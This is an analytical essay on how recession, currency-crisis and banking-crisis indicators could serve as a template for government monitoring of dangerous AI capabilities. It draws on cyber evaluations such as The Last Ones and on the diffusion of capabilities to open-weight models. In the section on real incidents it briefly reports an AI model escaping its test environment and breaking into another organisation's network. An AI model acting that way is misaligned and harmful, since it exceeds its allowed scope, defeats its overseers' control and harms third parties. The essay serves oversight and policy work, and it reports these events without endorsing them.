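# Early warning indicators from economics, finance and public health as a template for monitoring dangerous AI capabilities

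## What is an early warning indicator, and what would one for AI have to detect?

Early warning indicators are statistics that governments, central banks and health agencies track to spot trouble before it arrives. Economists use them for recessions and financial crises, and epidemiologists use them for disease outbreaks. Some researchers now want governments to build a similar system for artificial intelligence (AI). It would warn when AI models gain dangerous capabilities, which are those that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. It would also track how those capabilities spread and the damage they do. The older systems have been used for decades, and anyone can inspect their record of mistakes. We can therefore study what they need in order to work, and whether AI meets those needs.

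### Indicators, thresholds and signals

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because they think it changes before, during or after an event of concern. Take a restaurant owner who worries about empty Saturdays. The number of bookings by Wednesday is a leading indicator, because it changes before the event. The number of occupied tables on Saturday night is a coincident indicator, and the month's accounts are a lagging one. If the owner decides in advance that fewer than 30 bookings by Wednesday means trouble, then 30 is the threshold, and a Wednesday with 22 bookings produces a signal. The owner still has time to cancel a shift. The accounts will be far more accurate, but they come too late to help with that Saturday.

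Economists use the words in the same way. Eurostat's *Leading indicator* (2021), a glossary entry from the European Union's statistical office, gives stock prices and business expectations as typical leading indicators. In the United States, the standard guide is the *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) from The Conference Board, a business research group. Its coincident indicators, which include employment, production and personal income, define the business cycle that leading indicators are used to predict. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, help to confirm that a movement in the other two groups was real.

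A signal can be right or wrong, and so can the lack of one, which gives four outcomes:

| | The event follows within the stated period | The event does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Hit | False alarm |
| No signal | Missed event | Correct silence |

The stated period helps determine whether a signal counts as a hit or a false alarm. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1997) counts a signal as a hit if a crisis follows within 24 months, so a signal followed by its first crisis in month 25 is a false alarm.

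An old rule of thumb for American recessions illustrates the table. The rule treats three monthly falls in a row in the US leading index, which combines ten leading indicators, as a recession signal. The Conference Board lists thirteen such runs between 1959 and 2000, excluding periods when the economy was already in recession. Nine began in the twelve months before a recession or in the month when one started. The other four, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995, count as false alarms, though the 1978 run began only fourteen months before a recession and would count as a correct signal if the window were slightly longer. Each of the period's six recessions had at least one run within the window, so by this count the rule missed none of them.

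That score overstates the index's record because it dates each run by its first month. Readers could not see a three-month run until the third figure was published, and in those years the index appeared about five weeks after the month's end. The run tied to the recession of July 1981 began in May, so readers would have seen the third fall in early September, after the recession had begun. The runs that began in October 1979 and July 1990 were also late by this measure. The 1978 run, however, becomes a hit, because readers would have seen its third fall in early March 1979, about ten months before the recession of January 1980. Two of the six recessions, those of 1981 and 1990, become missed events when the index is scored with a twelve-month window and by what readers could have known at the time.

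Requiring four falls in a row removes the runs of 1978 and 1987, both false alarms when dated by their first month, but it also removes every signal for the recessions that began in 1980 and 1981. A stricter threshold usually gives fewer false alarms but misses more events. Kaminsky and colleagues set their thresholds to balance these two risks, and economists often score the result with the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the share of events correctly signalled. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens, whatever the indicator shows. When an event is very rare, even a good indicator will produce mostly false alarms.

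### Frontier capability, diffusion and incidents

A government could monitor three things in AI. The first is frontier capability, the most that any AI system can do. The second is capability diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developer to have it to other developers, to open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and to ordinary users. The third is incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it.

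The recent history of AI hacking does not divide neatly into stages in which one company gains an ability, then everyone has it, then something goes wrong.

AI models' hacking abilities advanced sharply in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so the result applies to small and weakly defended systems. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into a harder network in every completed run, with their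 cyber safeguards switched off, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in.

The capability spread almost at once to a second developer, and more slowly to open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, became the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model in that test, GLM-5.2, got no further than around step 11 of the attack simulation The Last Ones. A full run with it cost roughly $46, compared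 with $85 for the older closed models that it matched.

The AI Security Institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of that spring, so adding 4 to 7 months to April may not give the date when anyone could download the skills of Mythos Preview. Other evidence also suggests that the lag varies. In a UK-US test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October Moonshot released a successor that it says rivals the best American models at coding. The company also says that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If that is right, coding and hacking skills can spread at different rates, partly by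 a developer's choice.

Real incidents provide a third timeline. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all of the work. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. By mid-August suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services and benefits if the threat looks large, but the dates are what matter here. The first incident came about half a year before any model finished The Last Ones. People still directed that campaign at important moments, and a model with human help can do damage well before it can pass a test alone.

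Monitoring only frontier tests would therefore have given late warning of the espionage campaign, while monitoring only incidents would not have shown how long defenders had before cheap open-weight models caught up. Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on the event in question. The April test result is a lagging indicator that a company has built a model skilled at hacking, and a leading indicator that criminals may soon have one.

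### Where the idea came from

The indicator approach dates from the 1930s, when the economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled a list of statistics that tended to turn before, with or after the American economy. The US government began publishing a monthly report of such indicators in 1961. According to The Conference Board, a series had to pass six tests to get onto the list: it had to fit past business cycles, keep consistent timing, make economic sense, rest on reliable data, move smoothly from month to month, and be published promptly. No single series fully passes, which is one reason for combining them in an index. In the 1990s, currency crises in Europe, Mexico and Asia led economists to try a similar approach in finance.

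In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should track AI with regular figures, like the inflation figures they use to steer the economy. They criticized governments for relying on occasional meetings of experts to learn about AI. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught officials unprepared, although researchers had worked openly on the underlying technology for years.

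Their proposal covers two areas. The first is AI systems already in use, where governments would test for bias and unreliability and keep a national count of concrete harms. One model for this was a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems. That study measured performance at one point in time, while Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous measurement. The second area is new capabilities. Governments would follow research papers and scores on standard tests, as well as the computing power, data, money and skilled people that go into AI.

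Inputs are the main reason to expect early warning, since they can change before performance does. Training language models with more computing power has made them more capable, in both useful and harmful ways. A government that knew where companies were using computing power on a large scale would know early who was likely to build the most capable systems. The authors also suggested that a burst of research on AI for cyberattack could prompt a government to spend more on cyberdefence. They predicted that without such monitoring, surprised officials would pass hurried and badly informed laws, and companies would fund measurements that suited themselves.

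However, the proposal is weak as a design for an alarm. Early warning is the last of six uses it describes, after others such as ranking products and directing research funding. It names many indicators but sets no thresholds, so no reading would trigger a warning. It also asks very little of companies, because officials would look only at what an ordinary customer could see. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

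Governments have since taken up parts of the idea. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2025 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

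### Five things a warning system needs

Early warning systems in economics, finance and public health depend on a defined event, past cases, timely data, a tolerable error rate and someone obliged to respond. It is far from clear that any of these exist for AI.

Researchers have to define the event first, because they can't fill in the table of hits and false alarms without it. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, treats "a precise definition of a crisis" as half of an early warning system. Edison, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, combined falls in a country's currency and foreign reserves into one index, and counted a crisis whenever the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Edison admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but two people can apply it to the same data and get the same answer. There is no agreed definition of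 this kind for AI, and *The Closing Window* points out how hard it is to turn a test score into a level of risk.

Analysts use past cases to set an indicator's threshold. Edison had 94 currency crises to work with, across 28 countries and three decades. There are only a few cases of AI-enabled hacking, though the number is growing. No AI-assisted biological attack has killed thousands of people, so there are no past cases from which to set a threshold for one.

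The faster an event approaches, the more timely the data must be. The Conference Board rules out quarterly figures as too slow for recessions. AI models went from their first success against a weakly defended network to repeated success against a much harder one in less than eight months, so an annual survey would miss the whole change. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about the same interval or less.

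How high an error rate is tolerable depends on what people do with the signal. Edison's model often missed crises and often predicted ones that never came, but Edison still found it useful as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary scrutiny of each country. That seems fair when a false alarm means a week of extra reading for an economist, but the same error rate may be too high when a false alarm holds back a product that millions of people want, or when a missed event means a serious attack.

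Finally, someone must be obliged to respond. Whittlestone and Clark acknowledged that, under their own plan, a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to decision-makers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) is more sceptical about prediction. It argues that governments should focus on being able to respond to many possible crises, because experts disagree enormously about when advanced AI will arrive and new abilities can appear abruptly. It also describes "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance what must be done, and by whom, if AI reaches a capability threshold, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. These commitments still need an indicator good enough to show when the threshold has been reached.

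## What can labour-market statistics teach AI monitoring?

People who watch for recessions have much of what AI monitors lack. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each US recession began. It has counted 15 since 1929, which gives researchers past cases to learn from, and new figures arrive every month. Even so, one of the best-known recession indicators gave a false alarm in 2024.

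### Fast counts and slow surveys

The fastest US labour-market figures come from administrative paperwork. People who lose their jobs apply to their state for unemployment insurance, and the Department of Labor publishes the number of new claims every week. Federal law also requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, which in effect makes the notices a leading indicator of job losses.

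These counts are quick and cheap because officials need the records anyway, but they leave people out. A graduate who can't find a first job usually doesn't qualify for unemployment insurance and doesn't appear in layoff notices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore surveys households every month to count people the records miss. Broadly, it counts people as unemployed if they have no job, could start one and have looked for work in the past four weeks. In two other surveys, employers report how many people they have on the payroll and how many vacancies they want to fill.

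The bureau sets its release dates long in advance. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists the date of every monthly report up to December 2027. A government that wanted to hold back bad figures until after an election would have to break a public schedule.

The first jobs figures are often wrong. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The same report lowered the totals for September and October by 78,000. Most of that came from September, where a gain of 60,000 was revised to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily. September's revision alone is more than nine times the size of November's reported loss, so it is too early to be sure that employment fell in November.

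The unemployment rate is steadier, because the bureau normally revises it only once a year, but it can still be misleading. It fell to 4.0% in November even though the economy lost jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to the workforce shrinking by about 178,000, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed.

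### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for spotting recessions, as part of a plan to send households money when one starts. The rule signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months.

In May, June and July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months, 3.60%, so the rule signalled a recession. The reading had already risen from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June, according to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

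The S&P 500 share index fell 1.8% that day. However, Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm doubted the signal. Unemployment can rise because employers fire people or because new people start looking for work. About 420,000 people had joined the labour force in July, and immigration had been high. Household income, consumer spending and business investment still looked healthy.

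The signal also crossed the threshold only narrowly. In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) repeated the calculation with unrounded unemployment rates and got 0.49 for July, just below the threshold. Their figure reached 0.54 in August. An economy at 0.49 is not importantly different from one at 0.53, but only the higher figure produces headlines about a recession.

Tyler Atkinson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared 2024 with earlier episodes, using the unemployment figures that people had at the time. In November 1959 and November 1976 the indicator crossed the threshold and no recession followed. It nearly crossed in October 1967 and July 2003. Atkinson, in *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable*, found that other statistics separated these episodes from real recessions:

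| | Signals with a recession | Signals or near-signals without one | Autumn 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic output | Growth near zero, or falling | Solid or strong growth | Growth of about 2% expected |
| New unemployment claims | Rising clearly | Roughly steady | Roughly steady |
| Household wealth | Growing slowly or falling | Growing well | Growing well |

On all three measures, the 2024 warning looked like a false alarm. The number of jobs, the most obvious thing to check, would have been a poor guide because it kept growing through the first months of the 1970 and 1974 recessions and fell in 1959 and 2003, when there was no recession.

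In real recessions, output usually slowed before unemployment crossed the Sahm rule's threshold, or in the same quarter, so the rule is a coincident indicator at best. It can still be useful, because the NBER takes about six months on average to announce that a recession has begun.

Atkinson reports that the Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 1976. Michaillat and Saez credit the rule with a perfect record from 1960 to 2022, but they used later, unrounded figures. Revisions and rounding probably explain the difference. A warning system tested on revised data is likely to look more accurate than it was at the time.

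### Would two thresholds have worked better?

Michaillat and Saez tried to improve the Sahm rule by adding vacancies. In a recession unemployment rises and vacancies fall, so their indicator is the smaller of the two changes. It stays low when only unemployment changes, as can happen after a burst of immigration. Because the indicator is less noisy, they could set a lower threshold without adding false alarms. It detected the recessions since 1960 an average of 0.8 months after they started, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule.

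They also replaced the single line with two. Below 0.3 points, there is no signal. Above 0.8, a recession has certainly started. In between, the probability rises in a straight line, so the August 2024 reading of 0.54 gave:

(0.54 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 48%

A probability conveys the uncertainty better than a yes or no, but the 48% is itself less certain than it looks. When Michaillat and Saez extended their data back to 1929, they had to lower the upper threshold to 0.6 to avoid missing the recession of 1937. The same August reading then gave a probability of 80%. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* also objects that the indicator usually crosses 0.3 after a recession has begun, so the risk below that threshold can't be zero.

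The predicted recession did not happen. The NBER has not declared one for 2023 or 2024, and since 1978 it has never taken more than 11 months to announce a recession. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) acknowledges that the Sahm rule, the Michaillat-Saez rule and rules based on interest rates all made the same mistake. The Federal Reserve's interest rate cut in September 2024 may have helped, but Atkinson's comparison suggests that the economy was never close to a typical recession.

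Michaillat then built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancy data and looked for ones with a perfect record. Before the slowdown of 2023–24, 1,521 of them had one going back to 1929. About a third of the 1,521 lost that record during the slowdown, including the one that Michaillat's method would have used since 1995. Michaillat tested 34 ways of choosing indicators, and the worst was to pick those that had given the earliest warnings in the past.

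The Sahm rule also performs poorly outside the United States. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test in 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. Japan's was 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the US threshold. Even with these adjustments, 37% of the alerts were false and 31% of recessions had no alert. An alert counted as correct if a recession occurred up to 12 months before or after it, and only about one alert in seven came before a recession.

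Economists had 15 American recessions to learn from and decades of consistent unemployment data, and their best rules were still wrong in the next unusual case. A threshold set after a handful of AI-enabled attacks will probably do worse, so monitors should check it against other indicators.

### Can employment reveal what AI can do?

Some economists treat employment as an early sign of AI's effects. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The three Stanford researchers followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far AI could do or speed up the work.

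They found no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, and there was no sign that they were dismissing more.

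The French evidence is partly similar. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

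Canadian employers have also been hiring fewer young people, but in November Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The main cause may be broader, such as a weak economy, though AI could still have made the decline worse in some occupations.

These results seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things. The American figure of 19% concerns the number of young people in work. In France, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office work. If a firm has 100 young employees and normally hires 30 a year to replace the 30 who leave, cutting its hiring by 28% leaves it about eight people short after a year, and fewer than eight if fewer people leave. A large fall in hiring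 can therefore accompany a small change in employment.

Estimates also depend on the choice of comparison. Without adjustments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and the evidence for it became weak. The data can't show whether graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI or because AI does the kind of work they learned at university.

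Remote work is another possible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people. AI can often do the jobs that people can do from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In the American data, though, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

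The sample probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The ADP data overrepresent large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem right to call their results descriptive and not to claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Even if AI did cause the change in employment, employment data would be a poor early warning of dangerous capabilities. A developer has to release a model, firms have to adopt it and managers have to change their hiring plans before payroll records change. Almost three years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first version of the Stanford study in August 2025. A model that can break into company networks might not change hiring at all. Employment data are better suited to tracking the spread of AI into ordinary work, which is one part of capability diffusion.

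### Asking companies about AI

Governments can also ask firms directly about AI. The US Census Bureau does so in its regular Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In early 2026, France's central bank asked some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees about AI. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds used generative AI, and that the share rose with firm size, from 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees to more than 80% of those with 500 or more.

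Those percentages include firms that use AI only a little or as an experiment. Only 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains. This may be why the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still described adoption as modest that June. If a survey asks only whether firms use AI, nearly all of them will soon answer yes, and the question will stop being informative. Questions about which tasks firms hand over to AI, and how often a person checks the results, would remain useful for longer.

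Firms' expectations about jobs are also hard to interpret. French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Yet the Banque de France (2026) found that, across euro-area manufacturing and services, firms using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms are quicker to buy new technology.

Since 2025, New York State has asked employers who file mass-layoff notices whether automation is a reason for the layoffs. In November 2025, US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

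This would give officials a regular count, but the count would depend on what employers chose to report. The DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes use AI as an excuse for redundancies that have other causes. Other firms may leave AI out of their reports to avoid bad publicity. Layoff notices would also miss most of the change in the Stanford data, which came from employers hiring fewer young people.

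### What an AI monitor could copy

A national AI monitor could copy the fixed definitions used in labour-market statistics. Early versions of the Stanford study put the gap for young workers at 13%, and the latest puts it at 19%. Two of those six percentage points came from a change in the main measure, which raised the early figure to 15%. The researchers published the early figure on both measures, and an AI agency should do the same whenever it changes a test.

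An agency that monitors AI will have to change tests often, because AI models keep mastering them. Economists faced a similar problem when the source of job vacancy figures changed from newspaper advertisements to a survey of employers. The two series overlapped in the early 2000s, which let researchers put them on one scale. The AI agency could likewise run an old test and its replacement side by side until it knew how the scores compared.

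A publication calendar would also be easy to copy. If an agency publishes results only when it has something striking to report, readers can't tell whether a month without a report was quiet or simply wasn't monitored. The agency would also need data that arrive at different speeds, perhaps weekly counts of detected misuse alongside slower, more careful capability tests. Atkinson could recognise 2024 as a likely false alarm because weekly unemployment claims had stayed flat.

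Other parts of the system do not transfer to AI monitoring. The unemployment rate comes from a sample of thousands of households, so no single household can change it much or has much reason to try. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each knows that a bad result could delay a product. Laws that keep individual survey answers confidential help to win firms' trust, but it is hard to conceal one company's results in an average of five companies.

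Labour statisticians can also publish a rough figure and correct it a month later, because most of what people do in the meantime can be reversed. An AI agency can rely less on later corrections. If it clears an open-weight model in March and finds a dangerous capability in April, thousands of people may already have downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

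## What can financial crisis indicators teach AI monitoring?

Banking crises are rarer than recessions. A typical OECD country has a systemic banking crisis in about one year out of 43, according to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). Researchers therefore pool data from dozens of countries to get more cases, which assumes that we can learn something about a crisis in Finland from one in Thailand.

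### The signals approach

Kaminsky and colleagues developed the signals approach, the standard method, for currency crises. Edison later repeated and extended their work, and explains each step in detail.

A researcher starts by defining a crisis. When investors dump a currency, the central bank can let its price fall or spend foreign reserves to defend it. Edison's index of pressure on a currency therefore adds the two together:

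pressure = % fall in the currency + w × % fall in reserves

The weight w makes both parts equally volatile, so neither dominates. By Edison's threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the average, Mexico had four crises in about 25 years (September 1976, February 1982, December 1982 and December 1994), which matches the usual histories.

Under this definition, one very large crisis can remove earlier ones from the count. Malaysia had five crises in data up to April 1995 but only one in data up to 1999, because the 1997 crash raised the threshold so much that the earlier five no longer counted. An AI incident scale that compared each incident with past ones would have the same problem after a very severe attack. A fixed definition avoids this. Edison also tried one, which counts any fall in the currency of at least 25% that exceeds the previous year's change by at least 10 percentage points.

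The next step is to choose a window. Kaminsky and colleagues chose 24 months, which Edison calls somewhat arbitrary. A signal at any time in the window counts as correct, even if it gives officials almost no time to act. For example, Mexico's loss of reserves crossed its threshold only once in the two years before the 1994 crisis, in December 1994, when the crisis was already starting.

Researchers then set a threshold for each indicator. The threshold is the same percentile in every country, such as the worst tenth of months, but the value at that percentile differs between countries. A 9.2% fall in reserves over a year counted as a signal in Thailand, while in Mexico the fall had to reach 49.5%.

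Finally, they sort every month into the four outcomes of the table in the first section and calculate the noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

Here A is the number of months with a correct signal, B the false alarms, C the months before a crisis with no signal and D the months of correct silence. Take a country with 300 months of data and four crises. If the windows don't overlap, 96 months come shortly before a crisis and 204 do not. Suppose an indicator gives 30 signals, 20 of them before crises:

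(10 ÷ 204) ÷ (20 ÷ 96) = 0.24

A useless indicator has a noise-to-signal ratio of about 1, because it signals as often in calm months as before crises. Researchers try a range of thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest ratio.

### Edison's mixed results

In Edison's data, the real exchange rate, which shows whether a currency has become unusually expensive after adjusting for inflation, had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of any indicator. In Mexico, all 31 of its signals came before crises. But across all the countries, it ranked 15th by the share of crises it signalled at least once beforehand. It signalled for months before some crises and not at all before others. Export growth had a higher ratio but gave at least one warning before 72% of crises.

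An indicator can signal before every crisis and still be nearly useless. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) tested the difference between domestic and foreign interest rates as a predictor of banking crises. It gave a signal before every crisis for which they had data, but the probability of a crisis after a signal was 15.6%, compared with about 12% whether or not there was a signal. They also found banking crises harder to predict than currency crises, partly because their sample had 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises.

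The Asian crisis of 1997 was a fairer test of Edison's indicators, because their thresholds came from data that ended in April 1995. Thailand had six indicators signalling in May and June 1997, just before it devalued. Malaysia and the Philippines also looked vulnerable. But Indonesia and South Korea, two of the countries hit hardest, had much lower estimated probabilities of a crisis in December 1996 than Pakistan or South Africa. Even the most alarming combinations of signals implied a probability of no more than 50%.

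Edison couldn't fully reproduce the original results, despite using the same data source. The International Monetary Fund had revised some of the figures, and it was unclear how Kaminsky and colleagues had handled missing months. An AI agency could spare its successors this trouble by archiving each test with its data and scoring rules.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known indicator for banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, statisticians take the total debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of the country's annual output, then subtract the long-term trend. If debt is 160% of output and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. They subtract the trend because debt can grow harmlessly for decades as a financial system develops. A large gap suggests that lending has grown much faster than the trend, and that many of the loans may be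 bad.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) tested the gap for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The paper counted a crisis as caught if the gap crossed the threshold at any time in the previous three years. It chose a threshold of 9, which had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of those that caught at least two thirds of crises. This threshold caught 80% of 30 crises, with a ratio of 25.7%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a false alarm rate of about 21%, so the warning was on for roughly a fifth of the time when no crisis was near.

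Britain had banking crises in 1991 and 2007, and the gap was above 9 before both. With a threshold above 11.5, the indicator misses the 2007 crisis, so the share of crises it catches drops from 100% to 50%. With a threshold below 9, it gives more false alarms and catches no more crises. Two crises are too few to set a British threshold, which is why the BIS uses a single threshold for all countries, even though their financial systems differ.

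An earlier BIS study of 33 crises, Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, gives results for several thresholds. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Threshold for the gap | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 26% | 21% |
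| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of crises an indicator catches against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, because catching a larger share of crises raises the false alarm rate by the same amount. A perfect indicator reaches the top left corner, where it catches every crisis without a false alarm. The area under the curve summarises performance in one number, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect indicator. For the credit gap, the area is about 0.8 in the year before a crisis. The curve doesn't determine which threshold a government should choose, because that depends on how much harm missed crises and false alarms each cause.

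Drehmann also found that, at a threshold of 10, a gap based on credit from all sources caught 70% of crises, while one based only on bank loans caught 48%. The bank-only gap missed the British boom before 2007 because much of the money came from other lenders. An AI monitor that looked only at products on public sale could make a similar mistake, since it would miss the models that companies use internally.

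### What a signal says about the chance of a crisis

A regulator who sees a new warning needs to know what share of warnings end in a crisis. That share depends on the base rate of crises, so even if an indicator catches two thirds of crises, the chance of a crisis after a warning may not be two thirds.

If an indicator gives a signal before 80% of crises and in 21% of calm periods, the share of its signals that are followed by a crisis depends on how common crises are. If 200 out of 1,000 periods come before a crisis, the indicator gives 160 correct signals and 168 false alarms, so a crisis follows 49% of signals. If only 20 come before a crisis, it gives 16 correct signals and about 206 false alarms, so a crisis follows only 7% of signals.

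As a rule of thumb, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a crisis follows around 50% of their indicators' warnings, but they caution that this figure depends heavily on their small sample. Elsewhere, their article describes a noise-to-signal ratio of roughly 20% as one false warning for every five correct ones, which would be true only if half of all periods came before a crisis. Even people who calculate the ratio can easily misread it, so an AI agency would do better to publish the probability that a warning is correct, if it ever had enough cases to estimate it.

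Some signals counted as false alarms are early warnings of a real crisis. The credit gap often crosses its threshold five to seven years before a crisis, and a three-year window counts those signals as wrong. Other signals are not followed by a crisis. In June 2017 the gap was above 9 in Canada, China and Hong Kong, and none of them had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years.

A second indicator can help. When Aldasoro and colleagues required a property boom as well as a high credit gap, the noise-to-signal ratio fell from 25.7% to 20.9%, but the share of crises caught also fell, from 80% to 68%. They accepted a property boom at any time in the three years before the credit signal, because property prices often stall shortly before a crisis. A rule that required both indicators to be high at once would have stopped signalling as the crisis approached. Something similar could happen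 in AI if companies published a burst of research on automated hacking and then started to keep their results secret. A monitor would be wrong to treat the drop in publications as evidence that the risk had fallen.

### The record around 2008 and in real time

*Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021), a newer evaluation from the US Federal Reserve, covers 28 banking crises in advanced economies, half of which came in 2007 and 2008. Just before that wave, the standard credit gap was above 9 in 13 of 21 advanced economies. Fourteen of the 21 went on to have a crisis, but the two groups were not the same. Australia, New Zealand, Italy, Norway and Finland had no crisis in those years, even though every version of the gap calibrated on the full data was large for them.

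That is still a respectable result for such a simple indicator, but it performed much worse in emerging economies, where the standard gap caught fewer than half of the crises. Beltran and colleagues ruled out shorter data series as the explanation and suggest that other weaknesses, such as government deficits and foreign-currency debts, may matter more there. A threshold that works for one group of countries can fail for another, and the same may be true of thresholds applied to AI developers with very different products.

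The credit-to-GDP gap is also hard to measure in real time. When credit has risen quickly for three years, nobody knows whether it is a temporary boom or the start of a new trend. Later data settle the question, and statisticians then revise the trend. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that the resulting revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. In late 2001 and mid-2003, the gap would have given false alarms that do not appear in the revised figures.

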